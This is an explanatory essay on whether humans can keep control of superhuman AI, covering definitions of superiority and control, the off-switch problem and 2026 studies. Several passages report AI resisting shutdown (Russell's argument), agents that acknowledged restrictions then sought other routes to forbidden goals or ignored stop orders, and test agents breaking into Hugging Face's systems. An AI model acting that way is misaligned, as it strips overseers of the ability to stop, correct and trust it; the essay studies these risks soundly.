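# Can humans keep control of superhuman AI? The arguments that link superiority and controllability

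## The question and the main answers to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is superhuman when it outperforms the best humans in at least one respect, as chess programs have done for decades. Many researchers expect AI to surpass people in most respects, and some expect it to do so in all. The debate over control is about whether people could still direct such an AI, correct it when it goes wrong, and stop it. The disagreement is partly about technology and how much time there is to develop safeguards. It is also about concepts, because some writers think the answer follows from what it means to be superior, whatever engineers build.

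### Good's machine and its successors

Much of the modern discussion starts from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good. The paper begins by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Christof Koch, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Scientific American). Since designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

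As the documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good's condition was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. People would need its cooperation before they had control over it, so its docility would have to come from something other than that control. Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction raised the point, and those who quote the passage still tend to leave the condition out. Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. It may never happen, since each improvement could be harder to find than the last. But the question of control arises for any AI that gets far enough ahead of people, whether quickly or slowly.

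The usual term today is "superintelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect whose "cognitive performance" is far above that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) uses the same definition. It doesn't require superiority in every domain, and it covers only cognitive abilities, not physical ones. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could therefore lack full superiority, which means being better than humans in every respect in which the two can be compared.

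The *control problem* is the problem of keeping a superintelligence under human direction, but writers define it differently. Bostrom asks how the sponsor of a project to build a superintelligence can ensure that the result realises the sponsor's goals. Caleb Rudnick's *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (2019) cites this wording and adds the requirement that humans could control the AI "arbitrarily", in whatever way they choose and not only in ways that benefit them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *If We Succeed* (2022), frames the problem in terms of power, which he defines as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. He argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and that if they build systems with superhuman intelligence, they will have to retain power forever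 over entities far more powerful than themselves. Described this way, the task sounds close to a contradiction, and some writers think it is actually contradictory.

The best-known image of the worry is the earlier *gorilla problem*, from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains machines of substantially greater intelligence. In Russell's account, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans about ten million years ago, and gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow them. The analogy has an obvious gap, since people design AI but gorillas did not design humans. Russell acknowledges that people have some say over AI, unlike over a visiting alien civilisation.

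### Control, alignment and goals

Control is people's power to determine or limit what an AI does. Alignment is the match between an AI's aims and what people want, whether or not people could enforce what they want. Either can exist without the other. Russell imagines a passenger who asks a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. The car takes the request literally and reaches 180 miles an hour. It is badly aligned, but it is still under control if the passenger can take the wheel.

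Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, considers the reverse case. Much work on AI risk aims at a "Friendly AI" that would stay sympathetic to human interests however powerful it became. Sparrow borrows the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does so. A kind superintelligence would still have that capacity. This would put people in the position that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky foresaw in 1970: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow admits that an AI with a guarantee never to turn against people tests the limits of this notion of domination, but maintains that people would still be unfree if the machine could harm them at will. Even readers who reject Pettit's theory of freedom can accept the narrower point that good treatment by an AI is no evidence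 that people control it.

Good called for alignment in 1959 and for control in 1965. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he predicted that machines able to design better machines would bring either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and concluded that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

It is hard to align an AI by writing down rules. Koch gives the example of science-fiction author Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It is unclear whether a superintelligence under this law should shut down polluting industries if doing so would cause a decade-long economic depression. People also disagree about which rules to live by.

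The *orthogonality thesis* is the main argument against the hope that intelligence would bring alignment with it, because a clever enough machine would work out what is right and then do it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, formulates the thesis as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A planner can use that skill for any end, including counting the grains of sand on an island. Making a self-driving car a better driver, to use Russell's example from *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, does not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

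Bostrom attaches caveats to the thesis. A very unintelligent system may not have the memory for complex goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a critic of the thesis, thinks no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals set by humans and yet fail to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replies that a machine might well be aware of the problems and still not treat them as problems, because its goals don't refer to them. This seems right as a reply to Brooks's claim as stated, since a machine can understand a harm without aiming to avoid it.

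The orthogonality thesis does not settle whether people can keep control, though. If a machine can have more or less any goal, its goal could be to do what people ask and to stop when they say so, but many other goals would give it reason to resist.

### Four answers

Most researchers treat control as an engineering problem that may or may not be solved in time. Rudnick describes the majority as answering "yes" whenAsked whether control is possible and then proposing methods, such as locking the AI in a "box" that prevents it from doing unwanted things. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' published views into three camps. Two expect superintelligence soon but disagree about whether its operators will have the technical means to keep it under control. The third expects AI to take over many human tasks without reshaping or ending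 civilisation.

The answers below are different in kind, because each of them links control to how far the AI's superiority extends.

1. *Superiority excludes control.* This is the exclusion thesis, and Rudnick holds a strict version of it. Anyone who can limit what a superintelligence does must be at least as intelligent as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human. Rudnick concludes that human control of a superintelligence is logically impossible, whatever methods people invent.

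2. *Full superiority requires controllability.* This claim, the requirement thesis, is a reconstruction: there seems to be no standard work that states it in this form, although one can assemble it from premises that various authors hold. The thought is that following directions, accepting correction and stopping on request are things that an agent can do well or badly. An AI that people could not control would do them worse than a good human assistant does, and so would not be superior in every respect.

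3. *AI will never be fully superior, because it has no human body or life.* The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is the best-known defender of the underlying idea, having argued since the 1960s that human intelligence depends on having a body. If that is correct, people will keep some advantage over any disembodied AI. Whether the advantage would be of any use for controlling it is a further question.

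4. *Partial superiority leaves humans able to keep control.* People already own software that is far better than they are at its task, and owning it has not generally disempowered them. The research group AI Impacts records this observation, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, as a key objection to the view that humans will lose control once AI makes better decisions than they do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", have defended a fuller version.

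The exclusion thesis and the requirement thesis could both be true, even though they look like opposites. A fully superior AI would then have to be both controllable and uncontrollable, so there could not be one. Dreyfus's followers reach the same conclusion, but this argument needs no premise about bodies. The claim about partial superiority concerns a different sort of AI, and it is compatible with the exclusion thesis as long as "superior" in that thesis means something close to superior in everything. If being ahead in a single respect were enough to rule out control, the two claims would conflict.

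### The chess engine

Chess engines show how easy it is to confuse these answers. Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today an engine on an ordinary phone beats every human. Yet anyone can switch that engine off, even someone who does not know the rules of chess.

A chess engine that is under complete human control does not refute the exclusion thesis, because it is superior only at chess, and ability has many other dimensions. Russell mentions a similar argument, that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, and counts it among those that hardly merit refutation. Rudnick's version of the thesis applies only to superintelligence. It explicitly leaves aside AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, because AlphaGo does one thing at a superhuman level and cannot do most of what an average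 child can.

The engine fits the other answers equally well, so it does little to support any of them. The requirement thesis allows for an engine that is controllable but not fully superior, because it holds that controllability is necessary for full superiority, not that it is sufficient. The engine also has no body and no life, but this is hardly why people can switch it off, since giving it a robot arm to move the pieces would not make it harder to switch off. The engine is an example of partial superiority under human control, but an AI that is ahead of people in one respect is weak evidence about an AI that is ahead in fifty.

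The switch works because the engine's skill covers only positions on a board and the moves between them. The power supply is not part of any position, so the engine's superiority has no bearing on it. Russell expects this separation to disappear with superintelligence. In his view, a machine that pursues a goal in the wider world and can foresee what people will do will anticipate the switch and take steps to prevent its use, because it cannot reach its goal if it is switched off. People could then no more switch it off than they could beat AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". Turing had raised the possibility of "turning off the power at strategic moments" in a 1951 radio lecture, but he had little faith in it. If Russell is right, how many abilities an AI surpasses people in matters less than whether these include the ones people rely on to keep the switch within reach,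 such as predicting what the other side will do.

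## What it means for AI to be superior to humans

A chess engine only plays chess, so it is clear what it means for one to be better than people. The comparison is harder when an AI is better than people at some things and worse at others. "Superior" could mean that the AI is better at everything, that it is better on average with abilities weighted by importance, or that it prevails when its aims conflict with people's. Arguments about control often start from one of these meanings and reach a conclusion about another.

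### Three senses of "superior"

*Dominance*, or full superiority, means being better at every ability. *Average superiority* means having a higher weighted average across abilities. *Conflict superiority* means being able to get one's way against an opponent who wants something else.

Suppose an AI scores 9, 9, 9 and 3 out of 10 on four abilities, and a human scores 5, 5, 5 and 6. The fourth ability might be handling physical objects. The AI does not dominate the human, because the human scores higher on the fourth ability. This would be true however large the AI's lead was on the other three.

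Whether the AI has the higher average depends on the weights. Let *w* be the weight of the fourth ability, so the other three share 1 − *w*. The AI's average is then 9(1 − *w*) + 3*w*, or 9 − 6*w*, and the human's is 5(1 − *w*) + 6*w*, or 5 + *w*. With equal weights, the AI leads by 7.5 to 5.25. The human leads only if *w* is greater than 4/7, or about 57% of the total weight.

This threshold also depends on the units. If testers marked the fourth ability out of 100 and left the rest as they are, the AI would score 30 on it and the human 60, and the human would lead once its weight passed 2/17, or about 12%, even though neither of them had changed. An average therefore needs a common scale as well as a set of weights, and there is no agreed way to choose either for abilities as different as proving theorems and comforting a child. Dominance needs neither, since it only requires knowing who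 is better at each ability. An AI that dominates is ahead under every possible weighting. The converse also holds, because a weighting can put everything on a single ability.

Who wins a conflict depends on more than scores. Suppose the AI and the human disagree about whether a machine should stay on. If the outcome depends on who can reach the plug, the fourth ability decides it, and the human wins despite the lower average. If it depends on talking a guard into leaving the room, the AI probably wins. The starting position also matters. Even an AI that dominates might lose to people who own the building it runs in, just as a strong chess player can lose to a much weaker one who has an extra queen.

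### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

The weights make it hard to say that AI will be smarter than people overall. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks this problem has no solution. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. If intelligence were one quantity, it should be possible to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, but zoologists have found no such ranking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but some of its other abilities are much weaker than ours. Kelly expects AI to be similarly uneven, with many new kinds of mind that are different from the human mind but not superior to it.

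Kelly also denies dominance, predicting that "no one entity will do all we do better". This prediction is hard to reconcile with the claim that the comparison is meaningless. If it makes sense to say that a calculator beats people at arithmetic, it makes sense to ask whether some machine could beat them at everything. His argument does undermine using "smarter" for an overall ranking without stating the weights.

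The prediction rests on the engineering rule that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised machine. This may be true, but a machine does not have to be the best possible at anything to beat humans. An AI that scores 7 on all four abilities in the example would lose to a specialised AI that scores 9, but it would still dominate the human. Kelly himself holds that human intelligence is specialised, shaped by what our species needed to survive, so the same trade-offs limit people. He also points out that every physical quantity has a limit, and asks why humans could not already be at the limit of intelligence. The limit could equally be far above human level, and Kelly accepts that machines have passed people in memory and arithmetic.

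Russell agrees with Kevin Kelly that intelligence has many dimensions, and he considers it meaningless to compare AlphaGo's intelligence with that of Google's search engine. But he replies that a machine could exceed people in all the relevant dimensions, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. He also thinks the worry about AI doesn't depend on this strong assumption. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so on Kelly's view humans would not be smarter than chimpanzees. Russell says this would be "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because humans allow it.

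The chimpanzee case shows that we can leave open what "smarter" means, because people can have power over chimpanzees without surpassing them in every ability. Russell has in effect moved from the average sense of superiority to the conflict sense. Kelly's objection has little force there, because one side can reliably beat another even when there is no overall ranking, as rock beats scissors in rock-paper-scissors.

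An unarmed person shut in with an adult chimpanzee would probably lose a fight, but humans control chimpanzees because being ahead in tools, language and cooperation in large groups has been enough. An argument by Kevin Kelly limits how far this applies to AI. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, and replies that curing cancer, for instance, takes experiments as well as thought. Winning a conflict also takes more than thought, so an AI that is far ahead in reasoning might still lack the information or equipment to get its way.

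### Human-level, general and superhuman

Some of the confusion comes from assuming that an AI will first reach the human level and then surpass it. *Human ≠ AGI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), challenges this with a thought experiment. A company announces a new AI and invites you to test it. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that its AI is human-level, and most people can't do these things either.

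Yampolskiy argues that human-level AI is not the same as artificial general intelligence (AGI), although many writers equate them. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, a standard humans do not meet. He takes an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who imagines cutting the roughly one million fibres of the optic nerve and reconnecting them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but the brain could not learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy. Programs, by contrast, can already predict a person's age from a picture of the retina. Yampolskiy concludes that a truly general AI would already be superintelligent.

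If the AI in the example improves in every domain, dominance will be the last kind of superiority to arrive, because the AI's fourth score will reach 6 only when it is far ahead on the other three. Conflict superiority could arrive much earlier. Yampolskiy expects it to, because he thinks an AI is dangerous once it is superior "in a few strategic domains".

Yampolskiy makes the more surprising claim that AI was already ahead on average in 2020. He argues that a single agent combining the existing programs for translation, games, art and so on would outperform any individual on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. This result depends mostly on how the problems are weighted, and almost all possible problems are ones that nobody has a reason to solve. The No Free Lunch theorem is also a difficulty for the claim, because it implies that any two optimisation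 algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Yampolskiy replies that the theorem would not apply to an agent that can choose among many algorithms. But a program that chooses among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem covers it too. For either side to come out ahead on average, some problems must count for more than others, and the natural ones to favour are those that people care about.

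*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and one other co-author, 2026) builds this kind of weighting into a definition. It rejects AGI as a flawed concept, partly because humans are not general, and instead proposes "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also fill gaps where humans have no skill. Someone has to decide which tasks count as important. Because the definition only requires that an AI can learn to exceed humans at these tasks, an AI could meet it while still being worse than people at many of them. Anyone who relies on a present weakness of such an AI for control would have to ask how long it would take to learn.

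The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to describing AI as "superhuman". At a conference in September 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio why he used the word for systems that lack consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence. Bengio, who defines superhuman AI as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", replied by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. Vallor concluded that they disagreed about people more than about AI. She thinks his definition reduces a human being to a versatile device for completing tasks, and leaves out intelligent behaviour that doesn't solve a problem, such as playing with one's child. She notes that people don't ordinarily call a cheetah superhuman because it outruns them. She thinks the word fits Superman because he loves and grieves as humans do, only more so.

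The objection seems right about the word "superhuman", which should imply only that an AI performs better in some named respect. It also matters for dominance. If the capacity to love or grieve counts as a respect in which people and AI can be compared, an AI without feelings is behind in it and does not dominate, however many tasks it performs well. If that capacity does not count, the AI could be fully superior and still lack much of what people value in themselves. The objection does not settle who would win a conflict, since a cheetah catches its prey without being superhuman. Vallor herself agrees with Bengio that it is dangerous to put powerful but unreliable AI in charge of critical infrastructure.

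### The uneven abilities of AI in late 2026

Current AI resembles the AI in the example, with some very high scores and some oddly low ones. The high scores are clearest in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, solved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, working with the company's Claude models. As recently as mid-2025, the news was that AI matched the world's best high-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls frontier AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and reports that AIs, or people with heavy help from AI, had solved dozens of them in the previous few months.

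Success is uneven within mathematics too. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. That is still far beyond any human, since mathematicians had left these problems open, and each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

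At the other end are questions that almost anyone can answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 of them. (The lead author is Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind, not Kevin Kelly.) For one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

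The researchers started from "seed" questions that were easy to explain, needed no expertise, and would make a wrong answer from a leading model look absurd. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models available in the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then added three variants of each seed, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). This gave 136 families of four questions. In the strictest scoring, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly in all four attempts, a total of 16 correct answers.

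The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and with repeated attempts they could solve every family. But on average they were right all 16 times for only 85.8% of families. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, achieved this for 92.4% of families, and the weakest of the 18 models for 18.6%. If mistakes were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would be right all 16 times for only about 61% of families. The leading models did much better, so their mistakes must cluster on particular questions.

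Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. In the breakdown by Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, misjudging a position, direction or path in an image makes up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects another 23%. Visual errors are the majority partly because 316 of the 544 questions include an image, but questions with an image also led to wrong answers about twice as often as questions without one. Extra time to reason helps a good deal with text but helped far less with images. Current models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

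On the exam as a whole, the best AI seems to do better than the average human rater, even though researchers built the exam out of AI's mistakes. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, but that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the leading models' scores on a single try. A person who gets 90.8% of the seed questions right on one attempt cannot be right 16 times out of 16 in more than 90.8% of families, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is probably better than the average rater would do even on consistency.

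The exam does count against dominance, but how strongly depends on how finely one divides up abilities. If answering easy questions is one ability, the best models are already ahead of the average rater. But if counting mugs without steam is a separate ability, some people can do it reliably and some models can't. With fine enough divisions, a human will almost always lead in some respect, though that lead may not matter for control or for anything else.

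### Which sense each answer needs

The four answers to the question of control use "superior" in different senses, so some of the disagreement between them is only apparent.

The exclusion thesis needs conflict superiority, which means that the AI gets its way in any conflict with people, including one over whether to stop it. If "superior" simply means this, then it is true by definition that people cannot control the AI against its aims. The thesis becomes interesting when "superior" means something else. Rudnick's version, for example, starts from an AI that is more intelligent than every human, so it needs a further premise that connects greater intelligence with winning. The chimpanzee case gives this premise some support, but the possibility that the weaker side starts from a better position counts against it.

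The requirement thesis holds only if superiority means dominance. Suppose the fourth ability in the example is following directions and accepting correction. The AI with a score of 3 is then hard to control, but it is still superior on average unless this ability carries more than 4/7 of the weight. So an uncontrollable AI could be superior on average, and it could certainly be superior in a conflict. But it could not be better than humans at everything if being controllable is an ability in which it would have to beat them.

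People who think AI will never be fully superior because it has no human body or life are also talking about dominance. They need only one respect in which a human stays ahead, and Vallor's examples suggest where to look for it. Their claim could be true even if AI is far superior on average or wins every conflict.

The claim that humans can keep control if AI is only partially superior involves all three senses of superiority. According to this claim, AI may be ahead on average but does not dominate, so people can still prevail when it matters. Lack of dominance alone does not support that conclusion, since chimpanzees' better memory for digits does not give them control over humans. The conclusion holds only if the outcome of a conflict over control would depend on people's remaining advantages, whether in ability or in position, and it is unlikely to depend on an advantage such as being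 better at counting coffee mugs.

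## What it means for humans to control AI

The passenger in a self-driving car may be able to stop it but not to change how hard it brakes. The manufacturer can rewrite its software, and the government can ban it from the roads. Each has some power to determine or limit what the car does, but none has all of it. "Control" therefore needs defining as carefully as "superior" did. Whether people will lose control of AI may depend on whether "people" means its users or its manufacturers, and on whether "control" means having every order obeyed or being able to prevent a crash.

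### What engineers mean by "controllable"

Engineers have the most exact definition of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes an engineering textbook that describes the objective of a control system as making some output "behave in a desired way by manipulating some input". Whether this is possible depends on the system, and engineers have a test for it in linear systems, the simplest kind.

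Describe the system at time *t* by a list of *n* numbers, its state *x*(*t*). At each step, the controller chooses an input *u*(*t*), and the next state is

*x*(*t*+1) = A*x*(*t*) + B*u*(*t*)

The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input acts on it. The system is *controllable* if inputs can steer it from any state to any other. After *n* steps, the state is Aⁿ*x*(0), where the system would be with no input, plus whatever the inputs have added. By then, the effect of the first input has been multiplied by A *n* − 1 times and that of the last input not at all, so everything the controller can add is a combination of the columns of the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank *n*, meaning its columns point in *n* independent directions. If the rank is lower, more steps do not help, because they add no new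 directions.

For example, a house might have a living room with a heating and cooling unit, and a cellar without one. The state is how many degrees warmer each room is than the air outside. Each hour, the living room keeps half of this difference and the cellar keeps 80%, and no heat passes between them. With a semicolon marking a new row, A = [0.5, 0; 0, 0.8] and B = [1; 0]. Then AB = [0.5; 0], and the test matrix is [1, 0.5; 0, 0]. Its second row is all zeros, so its rank is 1, not 2. The unit can bring the living room to any temperature but has no effect on the cellar.

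If a door between the rooms is opened, a fifth of the living room's difference from the outside temperature reaches the cellar every hour. A becomes [0.5, 0; 0.2, 0.8] and the test matrix becomes [1, 0.5; 0, 0.2], which has rank 2. Suppose both rooms start at the outside temperature, and the owner wants the cellar two degrees warmer and the living room unchanged. The owner can do this by adding 10 degrees to the living room in the first hour and removing 5 in the second. But the cellar's difference falls to 1.6 degrees in the third hour, and no input can prevent it. Controllability in this sense means that the system can reach every state, but not necessarily stay there. People would want both with AI, since a machine that stops on request and then starts again by itself is not under control.

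A and B don't describe anyone's intelligence. Even the best engineer could not use that unit to warm the closed-off cellar, while a child could warm the cellar with the open door by reading two numbers off a card. The rank test establishes that suitable inputs exist, but someone still has to find them, and intelligence can matter for that. A large AI model is not a linear system, and it contains billions of numbers whose joint effect nobody can read off. Unlike a house, it may also predict what the person at the controls will do next. The engineering definition therefore gives no assurance that people can control a superior AI, but it helps identify the premise that Rudnick's version of the exclusion thesis still needs. That premise could be that people would never find the right inputs or that the AI would block them.

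### Four ways for a car to obey

Unlike a heating unit, an AI often has to interpret its instructions. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" He distinguishes four types of control by what the car does next.

- Under *explicit* control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway.
- Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
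- Under *aligned* control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a restroom and pulls over at the next rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control, it does not wait for an order. It stops at the gym, because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

The car makes more of the decision in each case than in the one before. In the last case, as Yampolskiy says, the AI is in control. He argues that none of the four cases gives people both control and safety.

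Aligned control is the hardest to classify. Suppose the passenger wanted to stop because of a smell of smoke. One car pulls over as soon as the passenger repeats the order, and another drives on to the rest stop. Both made the same wrong guess, but only the first is under the passenger's control. Yampolskiy's list doesn't separate how well a car guesses what people want from how readily it obeys when they insist. A commenter on von Wendt and Ellen's summary of the paper similarly complains that Yampolskiy examines two extremes of a "multidimensional space" and says little about the rest.

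Yampolskiy also sorts methods for controlling a superintelligence into two common categories. *Capability control* limits what the AI can do, by confining it or giving it an off switch. *Motivational control*, which is another name for alignment, means designing the AI not to want to cause harm.

### Meaningful human control

A weapon that selects its own targets may act when no one is watching, which raised the question of what it means to control one from a distance. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Governments have discussed the concept at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition.

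Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a philosophical account of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person might only press a button whenever a light goes on, and they propose two necessary conditions.

The *tracking* condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system must also be one that would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon may never have hit a civilian because it distinguished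 civilians from soldiers, or only because no civilians were nearby.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to realise that others may hold them responsible for those effects. The condition fails if nobody meets both requirements. For example, the programmers of a weapon may know its limits but assume that responsibility lies with the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

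On this account, control does not guarantee good results. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control over the weapon. The person in control also need not be close to the action, and could be a designer who finished work years earlier.

The tracing condition is demanding for superhuman AI because somebody has to understand the system's capabilities. Relative intelligence matters here, unlike in the rank test, and how much it matters depends on how detailed the understanding must be. People who cannot follow a chess engine's reasoning still know that the worst it can do is win. It may take much more insight to know the worst that an AI acting in the wider world can do. Neither condition requires a way to stop the system, so a machine could respond to every relevant human reason, have a designer who understood it well, and still lack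 an off switch.

### Definitions from 2026

*Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) argues that alignment is not enough for safety. It calls an AI system controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it with explicit signals while it is running, and if it remains as useful as before when there are no such signals. The last condition excludes systems that are easy to stop only because they never do anything. An order to stop must take priority over the AI's task, arrive in time and stay in force through later steps. When Li and colleagues tested AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, added safeguards made them somewhat safer but not reliably controllable. Evidently, an AI can have a good deal of safety training and still not reliably obey an order. The agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to reach the forbidden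 goal.

Chin and colleagues start from people and not from the machine. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and nobody controls a fair lottery, because wanting to win does not make winning likely. Being in control takes four things:

- the ability to choose goals and change them
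- a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
- parts whose own goals fit those of the whole

People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts, judges lose some control over trials even though no AI is running them.

At the other extreme, the definition oddly counts people as being in control even if nobody can stop a superintelligence, provided it dependably helps them achieve whatever goals they set. Chin and colleagues accept that people could keep control of the things they care about without direct control over AI. But the arrangement would last only as long as the superintelligence kept helping, which is why Sparrow would call it domination. This kind of control is reasonable to want, but it is not the kind that the exclusion thesis rules out.

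Official bodies tend to define the loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scenarios in which AI systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the earlier edition's wording was "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording also covers cases where a clear path exists but would be ruinous, such as shutting down the internet. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a September brief from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, sets a lower threshold, under which control is lost when humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system.

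These definitions classify ordinary cases differently. Suppose an AI agent spends an hour ignoring orders to stop, until engineers cut the power at almost no cost. Li and colleagues would count that as a failure of controllability. The UN panel's definition would probably cover it too if it kept happening, because the orders to stop would be unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would not count it as loss of control, because people regained control at little cost. Two people could therefore agree on the facts while one says that loss of control has already happened and the other says that today's AI is nowhere near it.

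Some writers avoid the dispute by treating loss of control as a matter of degree, so that a chatbot getting around one of its restrictions is a very mild case. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts this with the older single-threshold view, in which a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a scale of warning levels. At the highest, level 5, corrective measures no longer work and there are few options for containment.

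### Whose control?

Because the international report's definition refers to "anyone's" control, a superintelligence that perfectly obeyed a single dictator would still count as controlled, even though nearly everyone else would have lost any say over what it did. Control by one person, by a company and by humanity are different, and more of one can mean less of another.

If a self-driving car refuses to stop in the fast lane, its passenger has lost some control to the people who programmed it. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the car could still be under meaningful human control, as long as it follows the relevant reasons of other people, such as legislators. In their view, an automated car should follow society's traffic rules, not necessarily its driver's personal interpretation of them. Yampolskiy considers the opposite case, in which the user has control, and writes, "If a random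 user is allowed to control AI you are not controlling it."

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the UN's AI panel made this the subject of its brief. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats the break-in mainly as a failure of the model's alignment, when the company's oversight had failed. The panel says that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. Its graver concern is that training can produce agents with goals of their own, and better oversight of the company would not remove that concern. But Tucker and colleagues are right that a company can have the power to control its AI and fail to use it, and such a failure is not evidence that the AI can't be controlled.

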